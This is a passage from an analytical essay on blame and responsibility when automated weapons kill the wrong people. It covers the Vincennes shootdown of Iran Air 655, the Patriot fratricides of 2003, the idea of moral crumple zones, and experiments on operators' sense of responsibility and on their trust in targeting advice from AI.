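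The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* offers another explanation that puts more of the fault in the software. Vincennes first tracked the airliner as number 4474. When a nearby frigate, USS Sides, reported the same aircraft as 4131, the Aegis computer merged the two tracks and kept the frigate's number. The computer then gave 4474 to an American jet elsewhere. Captain Rogers asked what 4474 was doing and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the American jet. On this account, nobody misread the data, but Rogers was still using the airliner's original track number after the system had changed it during the emergency.

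The reassigned number could explain the answer to the captain's question. It explains less well why the coordinator made a string of reports, or why three other crew members shared his belief, though they may have got it from him. Both errors may have happened. We can't tell from the tapes, because the US Department of Defense's analysts could not recover what the captain and his two principal officers had called up on their consoles. Anyone judging the three men therefore lacks the best evidence of what they saw.

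David Carlson, the captain of Sides, saw on his own radar that the aircraft was climbing gently and noticed that it gave off none of an F-14's electronic signals. He concluded that it was an airliner. But he trusted that Vincennes, with its superior radar, had a better picture than he did, so he kept his conclusion to himself. The evidence was good enough for an experienced officer to identify the aircraft correctly, at least one who was not in a gun battle.

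### Who answered for Flight 655

Hardly anyone on the American side did. Crowe wrote that the shootdown "was not the result of culpable conduct onboard VINCENNES" and held Iran principally responsible, because its gunboats had started the fight and its controllers had let an airliner fly into it. Crist thought Rogers had decided correctly on the facts he had, but wrote that the air-warfare adviser's performance left "room for question". He also reported an administrative censure of one person, whose name is redacted in the published copy. The US Department of Defense told him in a memorandum to withdraw the censure.

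Crowe was harsher about the airliner, calling its failure to monitor the distress frequency and answer the ship's challenges "significantly negligent". But Fogarty had found that the kind of warnings American ships were sending did not make clear which aircraft they were addressing. A pilot climbing along his assigned route could hear a warning to an "Iranian fighter", or to an unknown aircraft at some map position, without realising that it was meant for him. The pilot, who died in the shootdown, was blamed for not answering even though he probably knew less about the situation than anyone else involved.

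Crowe's first public account was wrong. He had told reporters that the airliner was diving. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Fogarty's findings contradicted him on the aircraft's speed, its altitude and whether it had left the air corridor.

Crowe and Crist disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack. Crist thought the adviser's last report "may have been pivotal". A better altitude display, such as an arrow on the screen, could have saved the 290 people aboard if Crist was right. It might not have if Crowe was right, in which case Cummings puts too much weight on the interface when she treats it as the cause.

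Rogers met the control condition but not the knowledge condition. He had held fire at 20 miles and could have done so again, although he had less than a minute for the final decision. He lacked accurate information, but he had some reason to trust a team that had trained together for this work. The adviser is harder to excuse, since a glance at his console would have shown him the truth. But he was also the ship's voice on the command radio and was reporting on the gunboats as well as the aircraft. Fogarty's investigation recommended that whoever held that post in future should not have to work the radio. This implies that the Navy had given one man too much to do, which shifts some responsibility to the officers who assigned the watch duties.

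### Patriot's two modes

An officer on Vincennes had to turn a key before the ship could fire its missiles, but a Patriot battery can fire without any action by its operator. John Hawley, who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist for the US Army, describes the system's two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode, the operator can abort the missile in flight.

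The contractor adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few other objects to hit by mistake. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a crew to manage each step of an engagement, so in the 1991 Gulf War operators switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds. The apparent success persuaded the Army to trust the setting. Hawley objected in a 1992 working paper on existing research about people supervising automated systems, but the Army took no notice.

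*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a ten-step scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At the fifth step, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At the sixth, it allows the operator "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". Patriot's two modes correspond roughly to these steps.

### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. It had begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry.

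The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They queried it by IFF and got no reply, so they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. The computer had classified the Tornado as a missile based on its flight path and lack of an IFF reply. The programmers had based the classification criteria on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, which made the criteria broad enough to include a jet coming in to land.

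Two independent checks might have corrected the classification, but both had failed. The Tornado's encrypted IFF was not working, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery had not received the simpler unencrypted codes that every coalition aircraft was using. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach their battalion only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and never saw the wider air picture. The board thought that with a fuller picture they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

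The sources disagree about how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence puts it at about a minute. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) puts it at less than ten seconds, and Cummings and Puscas both give operators ten seconds for a veto. The longer figure may run from the first appearance of the symbol and the shorter ones may cover only the last chance to intervene, but nobody has reconciled them. The difference matters for blame because a crew can do little in ten seconds except trust the screen, but with a minute they could have waited. The board believed that if they had, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

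But the crew could not have known that waiting would help. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and if the symbol had been accurate, a delay could have killed them. Even on the longer figure, then, they are excused mainly because they lacked this knowledge. The British board blamed no individual. Ivor Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that the battery had followed its rules and that the shootdown had no single cause.

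### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a further check before any battery fired. Hawley recounts that they left the batteries in automatic mode, because going back to semi-automatic would have been too slow against ballistic missiles, and had the crews put their launchers on standby. The computer could still initiate an engagement, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

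This gave one command two meanings. Bringing a launcher to ready had been a preparation for firing, but in automatic mode it released the missile once the computer had chosen a target.

In April 2003, electromagnetic interference produced a false track on Patriot's screens, and the system classified it as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge of engagements at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to be prepared in case he decided to fire. The batteries under him were in automatic mode, and either he did not know this or he forgot it under pressure. When a crew obeyed, the first available launcher fired automatically.

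The interceptor flew towards a target that did not exist. Near the end of its flight, this type of interceptor turns on its own seeker and steers into whatever it finds. It hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Hawley does not believe the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft, since their screens had shown a ballistic missile.

The director made what engineers call a mode error, giving a command that would have been right in one setting of the machine while it was in another. A later change to the interface removed this source of error. *Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a new control, "Weapon Safe", that requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. It has the same effect as standby, but it again separates preparing to fire from firing.

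### Two in eleven

US Patriot units carried out eleven engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed friendly aircraft, killing three men. (Cummings misdates both losses to 2004 and calls all three men pilots, though one was the Tornado's navigator.) The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged that eight of the nine missile engagements had succeeded and the ninth probably had. It called the missile defence "a substantial success".

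The Board also counted some 41,000 coalition flights during the thirty days of the war. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each flight gave the system one chance to mistake an aircraft for a missile and fire at it. Two mistakes in 41,000 is about one in 20,000, which would look excellent in a test report. But the crew needed to know how likely it was that the symbol on the screen was a real missile. Because so few real missiles came, nearly one engagement in five was a mistake. The record was worse still for anti-radiation missiles, because the only target the batteries engaged as one was the Tornado. An operator who knew only how rarely the computer mistook an aircraft for a missile would have trusted these symbols far too much.

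The Board concluded that Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software were poorly matched to conditions in which friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. The largely automatic protocol suited a heavy missile attack. The Board also found that the encrypted IFF had performed very badly, which was "not exactly a surprise" because exercises had revealed the problem many times. Batteries often lacked the data links that officers assumed they had, and could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. The Board recommended more operator involvement and control.

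The Army Research Laboratory began its own study in 2004, after the general in charge of air defence asked how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley led the study, and his team described two faults. The first was "undisciplined automation", meaning that designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to the crew without finding out whether people could do it. The second was the crews' automation bias, which the team traced to training in fixed drills and a culture of trusting the system without question.

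The laboratory's most damaging finding, in Hawley's 2007 account, was that a series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified the objects it tracked. The developers did not fully correct the problem in later software, and the information was never added to the crews' training or procedures. The crews therefore could not have known how far to trust a symbol on their consoles. Others in the Army had the test reports and years to act on them, so by the two conditions of responsibility they are better candidates for blame than either crew.

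Hawley had warned the Army in 1992, so he has an obvious interest in showing that the warning was right. But the Defense Science Board also found that operators had been trained to trust the software, and the Army's own board of inquiry said that crews with such limited training should not have been in charge of so lethal a system.

### The reprimand

The Army's board of inquiry nevertheless recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director in the F/A-18 case. The charge was that the director had failed to terminate the engagement, because the board thought there was enough evidence after launch to show that he should abort the missile. Hawley does not report whether the Army issued the reprimand.

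Hawley calls this an obvious example of hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how easy it was to foresee. Investigators who know that the missile killed a Navy pilot can pick out the data that pointed to a false track. The director had seconds to judge the same data, mixed with everything else on his displays. If he had aborted and the track had been real, a ballistic missile would have got through to the people he was there to protect. In Hawley's view, both Patriot crews did what they had learned to do and what their commanders encouraged.

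This is a good objection, but Hawley asserts it more than he demonstrates it. To show hindsight bias, he would have to say what was on the director's screen after the launch and how many seconds remained, and he says neither. The board's reports are classified, so outsiders cannot check its claim that the evidence was sufficient.

### Were these people moral crumple zones?

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, took the term "moral crumple zone" from car design. A car's crumple zone is built to collapse in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, Elish argues, the human operator absorbs the damage, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it. The term applies only when a person had little control over what the system did, others blame that person anyway, and the blame draws attention away from the system.

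The Vincennes investigators attributed most of the errors to people and found no fault with the machine. But the Pentagon then excused the people too, and the one censure did not last. The blame went to Iran and the airliner's crew. Elish's idea is about a system's operators, so it does not cover the pilot killed when the system shot down his aircraft. Like her operators, though, he was blamed for an event he could neither understand nor control, which made it easier to give little attention to the ship's procedures and displays.

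The term does not fit the Tornado shootdown either. The Patriot crew had little real control, but the British board named no culprit. It listed eight contributory factors, most of them involving software criteria, rules, equipment and planning.

The tactical director comes much closer. He gave an order whose effect on the equipment differed from what he intended, under an improvised arrangement that his superiors had approved, and he is the only person for whom the board is known to have recommended punishment. The last part of the definition is still only half satisfied, because the board proposed a personal penalty for him but did not protect the system's reputation. It also criticised, in general terms, the Army's training and its "fascination with and blind faith in technology". The people who chose the automatic mode and those who left the classification faults unrepaired do not seem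 to have faced a similar penalty.

A defender of the reprimand could reply that the director had more control than the term "crumple zone" implies. Patriot lets an operator abort a missile in flight, and the charge was only that he did not use this power. He directed several batteries and had a duty to know which mode they were in. The Tornado had been lost only days before, and the launchers were on standby for that reason, so he had been warned that the automatic mode could kill friendly aircraft. A reprimand is also less severe than a criminal conviction, and an army may reasonably use one to make sure that the next director checks the mode, even if this one was only somewhat careless.

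The argument from duty is the strongest of these. Ignorance excuses a person only when it is not their own fault, and he could have learned the mode by asking one question over the radio. But the board proposed to reprimand him for failing to recognise a false track in the seconds after an unexpected launch, when he had the least time and the worst information. A reprimand for giving the order without checking the mode would have been easier to justify. It would still have had to be mild, since the board itself thought the Army's training inadequate for so dangerous a weapon. It would also have been hard to defend without a similar reprimand for whoever decided that "ready" should also mean "fire".

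## Experiments on the operator's sense of responsibility

Mary Cummings, who criticised the altitude display on Vincennes, thought that poor usability was only part of the problem there and in the Patriot batteries. She argues that an interface can also weaken its users' sense of responsibility for the harm they do. She calls such an interface a moral buffer because it puts psychological distance between users and their victims. If she is right, even a screen that shows every altitude correctly may be dangerous, since an operator who feels that the machine made the decision may check it less carefully.

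### The moral buffer

Cummings proposed the idea of a moral buffer in *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004) and developed it two years later. The 2004 article is about weapons that need human input only when their goal changes. Her main example is a cruise missile that an operator over 1,000 miles away can redirect in flight within minutes. Earlier missiles took months of planning and could not change target after launch. She feared that commanders would choose new targets with less deliberation if they thought they were following the computer's recommendation.

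At such a range the operator neither sees nor hears the people she kills. Cummings cites Dave Grossman, a military historian and psychologist, who holds that soldiers find killing easier the farther they are from the victim. He reports many refusals to kill in hand-to-hand fighting and almost none among people who fire from a great distance. He thinks that video screens and thermal sights add emotional distance to the physical distance. Cummings also cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person, played by an actor, stronger and stronger electric shocks for mistakes in a memory test. By her account, 70% of the volunteers refused when the victim was in sight, but only 35% refused when he was elsewhere and out of contact.

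People may also see a computer as an authority. Cummings describes APACHE, a hospital program that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers intended doctors to consult it before deciding whether to end life support. But if the program is nearly always right, overworked staff may start to follow it by default and tell themselves that the computer made the decision.

Psychologists have long known that people feel less responsible for a task when they share it with a group. Cummings suggests that users may treat a computer as another member of the group and pass some of their responsibility to it. She would therefore involve as few people as possible in each decision, though she admits that nobody had properly studied this effect with computers.

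People can pass responsibility to a machine only if they think of it as something that acts. Airline pilots seem to think this way about automation that works by itself and gives them little feedback, since they ask "What is it doing?" and "Why did it do that?" Cummings also cites interviews with 29 male computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors even though they knew how computers work.

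One of Cummings's examples is a tool for planning lethal military strikes whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. Cummings thought such a cute helper could make the work feel like a game and add to the planners' detachment. She considered the defence that the dog might relieve stress, but replied that designers should not do this by making such a task seem fun.

### Evidence from other settings

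Cummings offers a hypothesis about weapon interfaces and supports it with research on other subjects. She did not run an experiment or otherwise compare planners who had the dog with planners who had an ordinary help menu, so the dog may have had no effect or merely annoyed them.

Milgram and Grossman asked whether people will hurt someone, which is different from whether they feel responsible afterwards. A bomber pilot may release his bombs without hesitation and feel guilty for the rest of his life. The authority in Milgram's laboratory was a human experimenter, so his results apply to a computer only if people defer to it in the same way. Grossman's comparison is also weak because a man with a bayonet and a bomber crew differ in more than their distance from the enemy. The crew work as a team and cannot see whether their victims are trying to surrender. The students in the interviews had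 not harmed anyone.

The argument from distance fits cruise missiles better than armed drones. A drone's camera may show its operator the people she is about to kill, and may keep showing them after the strike. This footage could restore some of the cues that Milgram thought were missing when the victim was out of sight. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a given interface increases or reduces the operator's sense of responsibility.

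### Having to justify oneself

Cummings did have experimental evidence for a possible remedy. In 2000 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published *Accountability and automation bias*, a study of people using an automated aid in a flight simulation. Cummings reports that participants who had to justify their strategies and results showed less automation bias and performed better overall.

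The researchers counted omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it, and commission errors, in which a person follows the aid's advice without checking it or despite evidence that it is wrong. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced most of the events they had to respond to but failed to announce six. These students missed an average of 2.44 of the six, while students without the aid missed 0.18, although both groups could see the events on the same gauges and map.

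Accountability also helped in a task closer to combat. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers had made accountable.

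These studies do not establish that accountability works by making people feel more responsible. In a master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) defines accountability as being prepared to explain one's conduct to others, and responsibility as having an obligation. He had 40 people play a simulation game with a computer partner, telling half that they would be interviewed afterwards and the other half that he was not collecting data. The two groups shared significantly different amounts of resources with the partner and got different scores, but their ratings of how prepared they were to justify their decisions did not differ significantly. Expecting an interview may therefore have changed what people did without changing how accountable they felt, although a study this small could easily have missed a difference in the ratings.

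In a study of airline-type cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, by contrast, making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But the pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only in a later analysis, and it may simply mean that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check their instruments. Soldiers are more like these pilots than like students, because soldiers already know they may have to explain a mistake to their superiors. Reminding an air-defence crew that they will answer for their decisions may therefore have little effect.

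### A delivery drone with fewer options

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an interface changes how responsible its users feel. The study analysed the answers of 274 of the 280 people recruited online. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos from an autonomous delivery drone. In each video the drone got into difficulty, for example because of bad weather or a broken camera, and a sound signalled that the participant should take over. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

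Faas and colleagues told participants that an AI system had removed unsafe actions by greying them out. Depending on their group, participants could select six, four, two or one of the actions. The AI was simulated and never removed the correct action in the first nine videos. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that people in all four groups would experience at least one. Participants then rated statements from 1 to 7, including "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

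Participants with only one selectable action felt significantly less responsible than those with two, four or six. The other three groups did not differ significantly from one another. The study was large enough to detect medium-sized effects but may have missed smaller ones.

Accuracy, measured only on the first nine videos, followed the same pattern. The group with one action did better and decided faster than the others, while the groups with two, four and six actions performed about equally well. But the single action was always correct, so participants could go wrong only by rejecting it or running out of time, and their higher score was mostly due to the machine. Participants with two actions still felt responsible but did no better than those with all six, perhaps because the AI removed actions that few people would have chosen anyway. No level of restriction improved performance while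 leaving people with a real choice.

Faas and colleagues also asked about the two conditions of responsibility, causal connection and knowledge. Participants with only one action agreed less strongly that they had caused the crash or could have prevented it, and they thought they had understood and foreseen it less well. They felt less responsible where they also thought they had less control, which suggests that they were not just looking for an excuse.

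Participants rated the developer's responsibility about the same in all four groups, so they did not transfer the lost responsibility there. It is less clear whether the AI's share changed. Faas and colleagues say in their abstract that judgements about the AI did not change, but their results include a significant difference in these judgements between participants with one action and those with six.

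The main result has another possible explanation. Participants with several actions had probably crashed some drones in the first nine videos by choosing badly, while those with one action had probably crashed none. When the questionnaire asked about "the crash", the first group may have been thinking partly of earlier crashes that really were their fault. A version of the experiment in which everyone crashed the same number of times, for similar reasons, would show how much of the difference came from the number of actions.

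The participants were civilians without special training, the drone was unarmed, and nobody could get hurt. They reported how responsible they felt in a single answer on a questionnaire. Participants offered only one action could not save the delivery drone by rejecting that action, whereas an operator who refuses to approve a strike normally prevents the deaths it would cause. An operator with a single "approve" button and time to refuse therefore has more control than those participants had, and may feel more responsible.

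### Cadets who had to decide whether to attack

Adriana Salatino and colleagues came closer to the military case in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025). Cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk of collateral damage. Some decisions were morally hard and others straightforward. The cadets worked without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. The AI's advice influenced their decisions in the hard cases.

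The researchers used an explicit and an implicit measure of the cadets' experience. On the explicit measure, the cadets said they were less responsible when either AI was advising them, whether it favoured attacking or holding back. The implicit measure was of the sense of agency, the experience of being the author of one's actions and their effects, and it rose in the morally hard cases.

Implicit measures of the sense of agency usually rely on people's perception of time. Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) explain the method, which they used with Belgian cadets, in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency and outcome processing*. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the delay. People give shorter estimates when they pressed the key voluntarily than when something else, such as a magnetic pulse to the brain, moved their finger.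 Their estimates are even shorter when they made a choice that mattered to them. Researchers therefore treat shorter estimates as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

Using estimates of a short delay to measure agency is attractive because people do not know what their estimates reveal. When asked directly how responsible they are, they may protect their reputation or exaggerate their own importance. But time estimates do not measure agency alone. A hard decision may make people pay closer attention, which could also change their estimates.

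The cadets' two results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Explicit responsibility was lower with AI advice than without it, while implicit agency was higher in hard cases than in easy ones. A cadet could have a strong implicit sense of agency in a hard case and still say that she was less responsible because a machine had advised her.

Even in a single comparison, the two measures could diverge. The time estimate concerns the link between pressing a key and what follows, while rating one's responsibility means judging the whole situation, including who else contributed. A soldier who fires on a direct order may be certain that he pulled the trigger and still think that most of the responsibility lies with the officer. The implicit measure would then be high and the explicit one low, though he has made no error. Caspar and colleagues note that the two kinds of measure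 reflect different levels at which people represent their own actions and depend on different parts of the brain.

Experiments by Caspar and colleagues suggest that findings from civilians may not apply to soldiers. Participants could give another person painful shocks for money, either by free choice or on the experimenter's orders. Civilian students had a weaker implicit sense of agency when they followed orders. Junior cadets showed no such difference, because their sense of agency was already lower than the students' when they chose freely. Senior cadets, who were further into their officer training, had a weaker sense of agency under orders, as the students did. Caspar and colleagues tested different people at each stage instead of following the same cadets through training, so they cannot be sure that training caused the difference, but a private and an officer may still experience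 the same approval screen differently.

### Four seconds or fifteen

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Salatino and colleagues examined whether a shorter deadline also affects how responsible people feel. Their participants were 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels, who again played drone operators. They made decisions with or without a recommendation from an AI, and had 15 seconds to decide in some blocks and 4 in others. After each decision, they saw its outcome and rated how responsible they felt, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (fully).

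| Condition | Average responsibility rating |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 75.22 |
| With AI | 69.11 |
| 15 seconds | 73.26 |
| 4 seconds | 70.82 |
| Morally hard cases, 15 seconds | 73.82 |
| Morally hard cases, 4 seconds | 70.28 |

All three differences are statistically significant but small. AI advice lowered the average responsibility rating by about six points on a 200-point scale, and the shorter deadline lowered it by less than three. Even with AI advice, participants placed themselves much closer to "fully responsible" than to the middle of the scale, which gives little support to the idea that a machine's recommendation makes officers disown their decisions.

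Salatino and colleagues took the lower ratings under time pressure as support for their prediction that people in a hurry would rely more on the AI, but the ratings measured responsibility, not reliance. Participants attacked in about 96% of the cases where an attack was clearly justified, 60% of the morally hard cases and 2% of those where it was clearly wrong. The researchers report no effect of the AI or the deadline on these figures, even though participants felt slightly less responsible.

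The deadline also worked differently from the one in a Patriot battery, which in automatic mode fires unless the operator stops it in time. When participants in Brussels missed the deadline, the program moved on to the next case. None of them therefore experienced having failed to stop an attack, which management by exception makes likely.

### Why feeling less responsible is no excuse

How much blame an operator deserves depends on what she could do and know. Suppose two operators approve the same unlawful strike on identical consoles, with a minute of clear video and a working "refuse" button. One is horrified by what she has done, and the other feels that the computer decided. The second operator had just as much control and knowledge as the first, so she is just as responsible. If not feeling responsible were an excuse, people could escape blame by becoming callous.

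The same small drop in a rating can therefore be justified in one case and unjustified in another. When Salatino and colleagues cut the time from 15 seconds to 4, participants had less opportunity to understand the situation, so it was reasonable for them to feel somewhat less responsible. The AI's recommendation did not reduce their information or their power to decide, because they had seen the details of the case before the recommendation appeared and could ignore it. Unless the advice misled them in a way they could not have noticed, they remained as responsible as they were without it.

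People may also feel more responsible than they are. In Faas and colleagues' last video, every action led to a crash, so participants with six actions could no more save the drone than participants with one. If their ratings were about that crash, they felt responsible for something they could not have prevented. They had no way of knowing this, because the screen appeared to offer a choice. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering operators "pseudo-choices". A weapon's interface might offer three ways to carry out a strike and no practical way to refuse it. An operator who picked one could feel guilty for years about a decision that others had effectively made. She would then be a moral crumple zone, blamed by herself as well as by them.

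Some people seem to want to feel less responsible. *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* describes an experiment in which participants divided money between themselves and another person and could involve an AI. Those who involved the AI gave away significantly less. People who normally cared more about others were especially likely to involve it, perhaps because acting selfishly would otherwise have troubled them more. Scientific American reported another set of experiments, in which people cheated more when they delegated a task to an AI, particularly if they could instruct it without openly asking it to cheat. These experiments concerned everyday selfishness or dishonesty, and killing may be different. But a person who uses a machine to avoid feeling guilty has chosen to do so, which is hardly a reason to blame him less.

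An operator can know enough to be responsible for a strike even if a moral buffer makes the people on her screen seem unreal to her. Her defender could argue that she may not fully know what she is doing, in which case the knowledge condition fails. Milgram's remark about bomber crews, which Cummings quotes, helps to answer this objection. He wrote that a bombardier "can reasonably suppose that his weapons will inflict suffering and death", although the knowledge does not move him. That is enough knowledge to make him responsible. The operator would have an excuse if the display had concealed the people altogether, for instance by showing a crowded house as empty.

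An armed force that knew a display made its operators careless about killing would be wrong to keep using it, even if the operators were still to blame for their carelessness. The evidence for such an effect is weak so far. Pilots who felt accountable checked their instruments more, but nobody has shown that feeling accountable caused the checking. The officers in Brussels felt less responsible, but no change in their attacks was reported.

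Operators' feelings can still give an investigator a clue. When participants in Faas and colleagues' study felt less responsible, it was because the screen had left them with nothing to decide. If a whole crew says the machine was really in charge, the investigator should find out which buttons worked, what the display showed and how many seconds the crew had.

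## Tests of whether soldiers follow a machine's targeting advice

The officers in Brussels felt slightly less responsible when an AI advised them, but the researchers reported no change in their attacks. Many critics of military AI fear such a change because they expect operators to approve whatever target the software proposes, making the human decision a formality.

The fear that soldiers will defer too readily to targeting software has an experimental basis that predates the software. In an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, students monitored gauges with or without an automated aid. When the aid failed to announce events, the students who had it missed far more of them than the students who worked without it. But no lives depended on what the students did, and the aid never recommended killing anyone.

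The legal scholar Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, complains that writers on law and ethics often assume that automation bias affects targeting, without any evidence from targeting itself. He thinks they also overlook algorithm aversion. Other research suggests that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high.

To test whether operators judge a machine's targeting advice or simply follow it, an experimenter has to know which proposals were wrong, and compare how often each operator accepts good advice with how often she accepts bad advice. Approval rates alone cannot distinguish a careful operator from a careless one. Suppose two operators each approve nine proposals out of ten. One studies the video every time and turns down the proposal that shows a school, while the other turns one down because she is uneasy about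 agreeing so often. A careful operator accepts far more of the good advice than of the bad. An operator with automation bias accepts nearly all of both, and one with algorithm aversion rejects much of both.

### A replica of a targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers replicated the interface and functions of a real targeting decision-support system and tested how the replica affected combat decisions. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Adding "explainable AI" features, which show users some of the basis for a recommendation, reduced the aversion and led participants to evaluate the recommendations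 more thoughtfully.

Shereshevsky describes what appears to be the same study, which he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system. The difference was clearest when expected collateral damage was high. He writes that more detailed information "eliminated" the difference, a stronger claim than the abstract makes. He also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

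According to a reader's comment at Schneier on Security, the extra information shown in the second experiment's scenarios was three pieces of source data. If that is right, participants learned more about the target and could judge it themselves instead of deciding how far to trust the software. An explanation of how the software had weighed the data might not have had the same effect.

Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias. In the comparison he describes, participants deferred to the machine less than to human analysts, but they may still have deferred too much to both. If officers approved 95% of the analysts' targets and 85% of the machine's, the experiment would count as evidence of algorithm aversion, yet an officer who approves 85% of targets may not be examining them closely. Trust in colleagues is not a safe standard of comparison either. The air-warfare adviser on Vincennes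 erred by believing the men reporting to him when his own console would have shown that they were wrong.

Aversion also looks like a virtue mainly because the machine was proposing strikes, so an officer who distrusts it tends to spare people. If the machine instead warned that a building was full of civilians, the same distrust could lead her to approve a strike that killed them.

The experimenters had thought either result was possible. The University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, suggests that officers might defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or might prefer human analysts because they worry about the technology's limits and about gaps in accountability. The worry about accountability could be self-interested. An officer who approves an analyst's target has a colleague to share the blame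 if it turns out to be a family home, but if the target came from software, she may have to take the blame alone. Kneer and Christen's respondents did blame a general more when he had sent an AI instead of a human pilot. It is unknown whether the Israeli participants reasoned this way, but if they did, the prospect of being held responsible was affecting their decisions before anything had gone wrong.

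### Random advice about whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found nearly the opposite. They ran a drone-warfare simulation with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online, and reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In each of twelve rounds, participants saw eight grey images for 650 milliseconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians and how confident they were.

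Next, a robot gave its opinion. It had introduced itself as fallible, but participants did not know that its opinions were random. It contradicted them in half the rounds, regardless of whether they were right. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. Nobody told them during the task whether they had been correct.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
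| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed their identification when it disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision about the missile when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The online participants ended up less accurate than a coin toss. This was possible because their first answers were usually right, so a robot that contradicted them was usually wrong.

Whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen made no difference in the laboratory. In the online experiment, people changed their minds in 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box, compared with 67.9% for an animated humanoid. The effect therefore depends little on a humanlike appearance, which matters because a weapon's console is likely to look more like the text box.

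Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people have a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI. They suggest that participants might have noticed that the robot was faulty because it disagreed with them in six of the twelve rounds. But participants could not have used this to tell a random robot from one as accurate as themselves. Two observers who are each right 72% of the time, and who make their mistakes independently, will disagree in about 40% of rounds, or about five out of twelve.

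On average, the online participants rated the robot as better at the task than they were. Someone who believes this has good reason to follow the robot when it disagrees, but the participants had seen no evidence of its accuracy. The experiment therefore shows more about how readily people assume a machine is competent than about their willingness to ignore what they see.

Participants also did not follow the machine's advice blindly. Those who changed their answer had been less confident in it than those who kept it (about 49 compared with 66 on a 100-point scale in the laboratory). Participants changed their answer less often when it had been correct or when they had first identified the people as civilians. Even so, a participant who had correctly identified civilians could be persuaded to fire at them by advice from a machine that had no information about the targets.

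### Cadets who could check the aircraft

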